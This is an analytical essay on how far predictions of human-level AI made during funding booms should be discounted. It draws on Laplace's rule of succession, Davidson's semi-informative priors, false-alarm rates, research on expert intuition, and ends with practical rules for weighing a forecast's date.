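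The point about names goes back to Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked programmers for calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Mitchell extends this to tests with names such as "reading comprehension", which a program can pass by exploiting patterns in the questions. The warning still applies to tests of AI research, where outscoring human experts does not mean a machine can do their jobs. It applies much less to a computer-checked proof, because the name of the program that found the proof has no bearing on whether it is correct.

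Progress since 2021 has weakened Mitchell's fourth point the most. She drew on research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and doubted that intelligence could work without them. AI systems with no body have since done original mathematics and large amounts of paid programming. Much mental work evidently does not require a body, though physical work or understanding people still may.

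In mid-2021, Mitchell thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue, but no winter had followed by December 2026. The fallacies she described are still a good account of how honest people can become too confident, so a predicted date that proved too early is not in itself evidence of salesmanship.

### Changed minds or different speakers

The last explanation fits the 1980s and 1990s best. During the expert-systems boom, journalists and investors mostly heard from people selling narrow products. Mailing lists and futurist journals then gave a new group, who had been thinking about human-level AI for years, somewhere to publish. The best-known collection of predictions draws heavily on that group and on the people Kruel interviewed, so it partly reflects who was speaking rather than what AI researchers as a whole believed.

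The strict form of this explanation is false, though, because individuals do change their minds. Good and Moravec moved their dates later, as did the 49 machine-learning researchers whom Zhang and colleagues asked again in 2019. Kokotajlo brought his median forward by forty years between 2018 and 2020. Changes in who was speaking can explain why the number of published predictions rose and fell, but not why the same forecasters changed direction twice in 2025 and 2026.

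### The data a statistical test would need

No known study has tested statistically whether funding changes the dates people predict. Muehlhauser listed the causes of changes in AI funding among the questions he had left open. His sources often gave funding figures, but he did not compile them.

A proper test would need annual funding figures, adjusted for inflation, that separate work on general intelligence from narrow products. It would need forecasts from the same people every year or two, in answer to an identical question, and a record of who paid each of them. It would also need a measure of what AI could do in each year. With these, a researcher could estimate an equation such as:

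date named = personal level + b × funding + c × AI's abilities + d × calendar year + error

The personal level allows for some people always naming earlier dates than others, so a change in who is speaking would not be mistaken for a change of opinion. If money itself raises expectations, b should be negative, meaning that more funding goes with earlier dates even when AI's abilities are the same. If demonstrations drive both funding and predictions, b should shrink towards zero once the equation includes abilities. If researchers name early dates to win money, b should be further from zero for those who depend on the next grant or investor. The number d would be 1 for people who always say "twenty years", as in the old joke, and 0 for people who stick to a date. Because predicting an early date can also attract money, the funding figures should come from before each forecast.

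The abilities are the hardest part to measure. Researchers have traced METR's time horizon back only to 2019, and no single test would have usefully measured both XCON and a modern language model.

Surveying more people in the same year would not show whether funding moved their predictions, because they have all seen the same boom. For this purpose, the 2,778 answers from 2023 are closer to one observation than to thousands, and funding has had only a few large swings since 1956. The test would have to compare people in the same year whose own funding changed by different amounts, ideally for reasons unrelated to AI's progress.

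The 1970s offered a good opportunity to test whether money moved the predictions. Congress restricted military research mainly because of the Vietnam War, and the restrictions affected MIT and Stanford far more than universities without defence contracts. Michie had surveyed British and American researchers in 1972, before the Lighthill report led to cuts in Britain. Asking the same people the same question in 1975 could have shown whether those who lost money had changed their dates more than the others. A grant-making agency could run a similar test today by asking applicants for their forecasts before it announces its decisions, and again a year later. The most useful comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one.

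## How much to discount a prediction made during a boom

Nobody has measured the effect of money on predictions, so a reader in 2026 has little evidence for judging a predicted date for human-level AI. Many people judge it by how earlier predictions turned out. The founders of AI were among the most able scientists of their time, knew the technology better than anyone, and could point to programs that did what only people had done before. Yet the dates they predicted passed without human-level AI. Today's forecasters are also able, well informed, and able to point to impressive programs, and many of them have more money at stake. It is hard to see why confidence and credentials should be a guide now if they were no guide in 1960.

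Muehlhauser had encountered the view that AI is "prone to repeated over-hype" and that current projections are therefore probably too optimistic. This view is harder to rebut than Belsunces Gonçalves's suggestion that dates often follow funding cycles, because it does not assume that anyone is dishonest.

A cruder version of this argument relies on a single example. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten discusses people who argue that because coffee once caused alarm and proved harmless, AI will prove harmless too. Alexander replies that one failed forecast shows only that forecasts can fail. He was writing about the dangers of AI, but his reply also applies to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. A useful argument would need evidence of how often forecasts of this kind fail.

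### Counting booms with Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. It assumes that the chance is the same on every trial, and that at the start every possible value of it is equally believable. Then:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains the added numbers as two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, before the real record began.

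If each boom in which leading figures gave early dates is a trial, and the arrival of human-level AI is a success, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next boom a (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3, chance of success after one failed boom. After two, the chance is 1/4. Which figure applies depends on whether the 1980s count. On Muehlhauser's reading they don't, because the excitement was about narrow expert systems. Someone who sees the Fifth Generation project as an attempt to build a thinking machine would count them.

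Neither answer supports dismissing today's dates, since even one chance in four is more than many sceptics would grant. But the answers are also weak evidence for optimism, because the rule gives 1/2 with no trials at all, and one or two failures don't move it far. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* warns that the rule does especially badly when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.

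Davidson finds the same fault when he counts years instead of booms. He was estimating when programs would do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as any human. AI researchers had failed to produce such a program in the 64 years from 1956, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the period up to 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and 94% within 16 years. Davidson replaces the 50% chance for the first year with one between one in 1,000 and one in 100, which is easier to defend. If the first year's chance was one in 300, the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%.

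Under the same starting assumptions, the long run of failures lowers the estimated chance of success within 16 years only slightly, from about 5% in 1956 to about 4% in 2020. A much lower figure requires having believed, before any research began, that success would take many centuries.

The definition of a trial matters more. If a trial is a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power, rather than a year, many trials happen in a short time during a boom. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts researchers' time and to 15% when he counts computing power. A boom is then a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, as well as a reason to be suspicious of people who predict it. Davidson deliberately left out what AI could already do, so a reader in 2026 should treat his percentages as a starting point and adjust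 them for the progress since.

### Failures that come before a success

Inventions often arrive after predictions about them have failed. Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion passed thirty years before Deep Blue won. Carmakers missed their dates for driverless taxis, but Waymo's now carry passengers, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the missed dates that driverless taxis were a fantasy.

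People have also wrongly called advances impossible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out the principle behind one. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has cited this to warn against ruling out superintelligence. But people were right to call perpetual motion impossible, and Alexander, who once liked Russell's argument, now concedes that it resembles the one about coffee.

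One would therefore expect a string of failed early dates whether human-level AI is five years away or fifty. The failures will also look rash as a group, because the predictions with the shortest timelines are tested first.

### The false-alarm rate

A better test compares how often experts say "soon" when human-level AI is near with how often they say it when it is not. In an invented example, a reader starts with a 10% chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and believes that if it were that close, experts would say "soon" 90% of the time. Out of 100 such situations, human-level AI arrives within ten years in 10, and the experts say "soon" in 9 of those. The value of their prediction depends on how often they also say "soon" in the other 90.

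| How often experts say "soon" when it is false | False alarms | Correct alarms | Chance that "soon" is right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| 60% | 54 | 9 | 14% |
| 20% | 18 | 9 | 33% |

The discount depends on the rate of false alarms, not just their number. Thirty false alarms would count heavily against experts' predictions if they had 40 occasions to raise one, but would be unremarkable if they had 300.

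Even in the top row, belief stays at 10%. Experts who would say "soon" whatever the evidence give the reader no information, so the reader should ignore their predictions. Their optimism would be a sign that human-level AI is far off only if experts said "soon" more often when it was false than when it was true.

The real false-alarm rate depends on who is making the prediction. All six public statements from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection put human-level AI less than 30 years away. In Michie's 1972 survey, as Muehlhauser reports, only 27% of researchers said 20 years or less. With a false-alarm rate of 27%, the example gives a 27% chance that "soon" is right. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single survey and covers a period of 20 years rather than ten.

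Laplace's rule either counts the 1980s as a second failure or leaves them out. In this calculation, the decade suggests a lower false-alarm rate, because experts had strong commercial reasons to promise human-level AI during that boom and mostly didn't. The date given by surveyed researchers also stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022 while investment multiplied, which is further evidence that money alone does not produce false alarms. Neither case is much evidence about company leaders, who have given dates in only one boom.

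The 90% in the example is a guess, since nobody has seen how experts behave just before human-level AI arrives. The example also counts the experts as a single piece of evidence, because forecasters in a boom read the same test results and talk to one another, so ten of them may tell the reader little more than one would. If ten experts had reached their views independently and all said "soon", their agreement would raise belief from 10% to more than 85%, given a false-alarm rate of 60%.

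### When experts predict well

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is trustworthy only when a person's surroundings are regular enough to offer reliable clues and the person has had enough practice to learn them. An experienced nurse may sense that an infant is falling ill, because early signs exist and the nurse has seen many sick infants. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition, and Philip Tetlock's years of research found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

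Expertise is also narrower than people expect. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. An AI researcher may likewise be good at judging whether a training method will work but bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and may feel equally sure of both judgments.

Armstrong and Sotala compared AI predictions with a longer list of conditions that help experts. The only one they found clearly favourable was that people expect some errors. The prospects are better for a forecaster who predicts next year's score on an AI test:

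| What helps experts | Date for human-level AI | Next year's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | None so far | Within a year |
| A repeated task | It happens once | Many tests, every year |
| A problem that splits into parts | Partly, but the parts are uncertain | Usually |
| Agreement on what to judge | Definitions differ | The test settles it |

### Steady work and insight

Some problems need only effort and money, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", while others need a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Video games often come out late, but rarely absurdly late, even though making one takes much invention. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if it isn't their own, but the heads of AI companies are predicting the length of projects they run.

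Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom guess when someone will solve such a problem, though the conjecture's age in 2012 was some evidence that a solution was probably not close. But the hypothesis was precisely stated and lacked only a proof. If human-level AI needs a new idea, researchers may not know what problem that idea has to solve.

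Whether AGI needs new methods matters more for its date than investors' mood does. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI. People who think current methods need only more computing power, more data and gradual improvement tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think a few new designs are necessary expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. More funding should reliably bring AGI sooner if the first group is right, but much less reliably if the last group is.

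Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for steady work becomes stronger if the resulting models handle unfamiliar kinds of problem well, and weaker if their scores rise but they still fail on new problems. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power to 2030 has already assumed an answer about whether such models will handle unfamiliar problems, and should defend that assumption.

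### What yearly scoring has changed

Forecasters in 1960 waited decades to learn whether they were wrong, but forecasters today can check smaller predictions much sooner. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, and Prieto (2023) checked them for accuracy and bias in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports the reasons people gave for their forecasts. They had underestimated scores most on the cybersecurity test. Some had called the test hard without looking at how fast scores were rising, and others had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest dangerous abilities. A forecaster can correct either mistake the following year, but no one could have learned as much from Minsky's prediction of "within a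 generation".

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. AI test scores can also mislead forecasters. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was meant to stay hard for years, but the best score rose from about 43% to 86% between 2020 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the questions during training. A forecaster who correctly predicted the score might therefore have learned little about how much AI's abilities had improved.

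Predictions can help make themselves true. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a target for the industry, and he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon attract money and talent, which may bring it closer. This makes it harder to decide how much to discount predictions made during a boom, because the excitement that makes forecasters less reliable may also help their predictions come true.

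Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on AGI itself, and that a forecaster can be reliable on short-range, exact questions and unreliable on distant, vague ones. AI researchers know the technology and professional forecasters know forecasting, but there is no evidence about whose knowledge matters more for predicting AGI. Good yearly scores are a strong reason to trust a forecaster's view of next year, but a weak reason to trust a date in the 2040s. This difference shrinks as the predicted dates get closer. A forecast of human-level AI by 2028 is nearly a short-range forecast, although "human-level AI" is still just as loosely defined.

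### When caution makes forecasts too late

AI researchers learned from the disappointments of the 1960s. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term. This caution made them less likely to predict it too early, but it may also have made them less likely to warn correctly that it was near.

Suppose experts who fear embarrassment say "soon" only half the time when it is true, and 10% of the time when it is false. Their silence would lower the chance of human-level AI within ten years from the same 10% starting belief as before to 6%. Silence from the bolder experts in the bottom row of the earlier table would lower it to about 1%. Experts who have learned not to exaggerate are therefore more convincing when they predict an early date, but less reassuring when they predict a late one.

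In 1963, Claude Shannon gave another reason why forecasts put dates too late. He argued that people extend the recent past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative". That was poor advice at the time, at least about human-level AI, but it would have been better sixty years later. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI.

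In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes making this mistake. He had watched several people stake their careers on AI becoming enormously important and thought it was a bad bet. He writes that it succeeded more than he "could have possibly imagined". Like each example of failed optimism, this is a single case, and people whose similar bets failed are less likely to be the subject of essays.

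Predicting too late a date can harm a sponsor's work, and *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* makes this complaint against Open Philanthropy. One commenter accepts that the organisation's median estimate in 2020 put AGI about thirty years away, but doubts that this made much difference to grants for technical research. The commenter argues that researchers prefer to prepare for early dates anyway, because they have a better chance of influencing what happens then, and that Open Philanthropy spent heavily on the possibility of AGI within two decades when most people thought it remote. If that is right, a late median does limited harm to an organisation that also plans for the earlier dates it considers possible.

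Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues mention that it can divert money from present problems and lead to hasty rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. They recommend starting with measures that would be worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as employing people who can test AI systems. Governments could act without settling on a date by basing security rules on what AI has shown it can do, and help for workers on observed changes in the labour market.

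### Rules for reading a dated claim

1. Find out exactly what the date is for, and whether it is a deadline, a most likely year or a median. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many old forecasts were too vague to judge. If nobody could say afterwards whether a claim had failed, it deserves little weight.
2. Look up what the same person predicted before, and what made them change. A date that moved after a surprising result is more informative than one that moved before a round of fundraising.
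3. Ask how often people in that position say "soon". For a company founder the answer may be nearly always, so the founder's date should hardly change anyone's mind. An early date from someone known for late ones should change it more.
4. Prefer a forecast with a model behind it, as Armstrong and colleagues advise, because a reader can see what it assumes. Change the least certain assumption and see how far the date moves.
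5. Check whether the forecast depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. If it does, the range of dates should be very wide.
6. Discount by mixing the forecast with a starting estimate, rather than by adding years. A reader who gives equal weight to a forecaster's 50% chance by 2030 and their own 10% arrives at 30%. Adding years works badly for near dates. In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that optimism among experts made their median dates about two decades too early, but typical dates were then decades away, and the same correction would turn 2028 into 2048.
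7. Before relying on a date, work out what you would regret if it proved ten years too early or ten years too late. If the same decision makes sense in both cases, the exact date matters much less.
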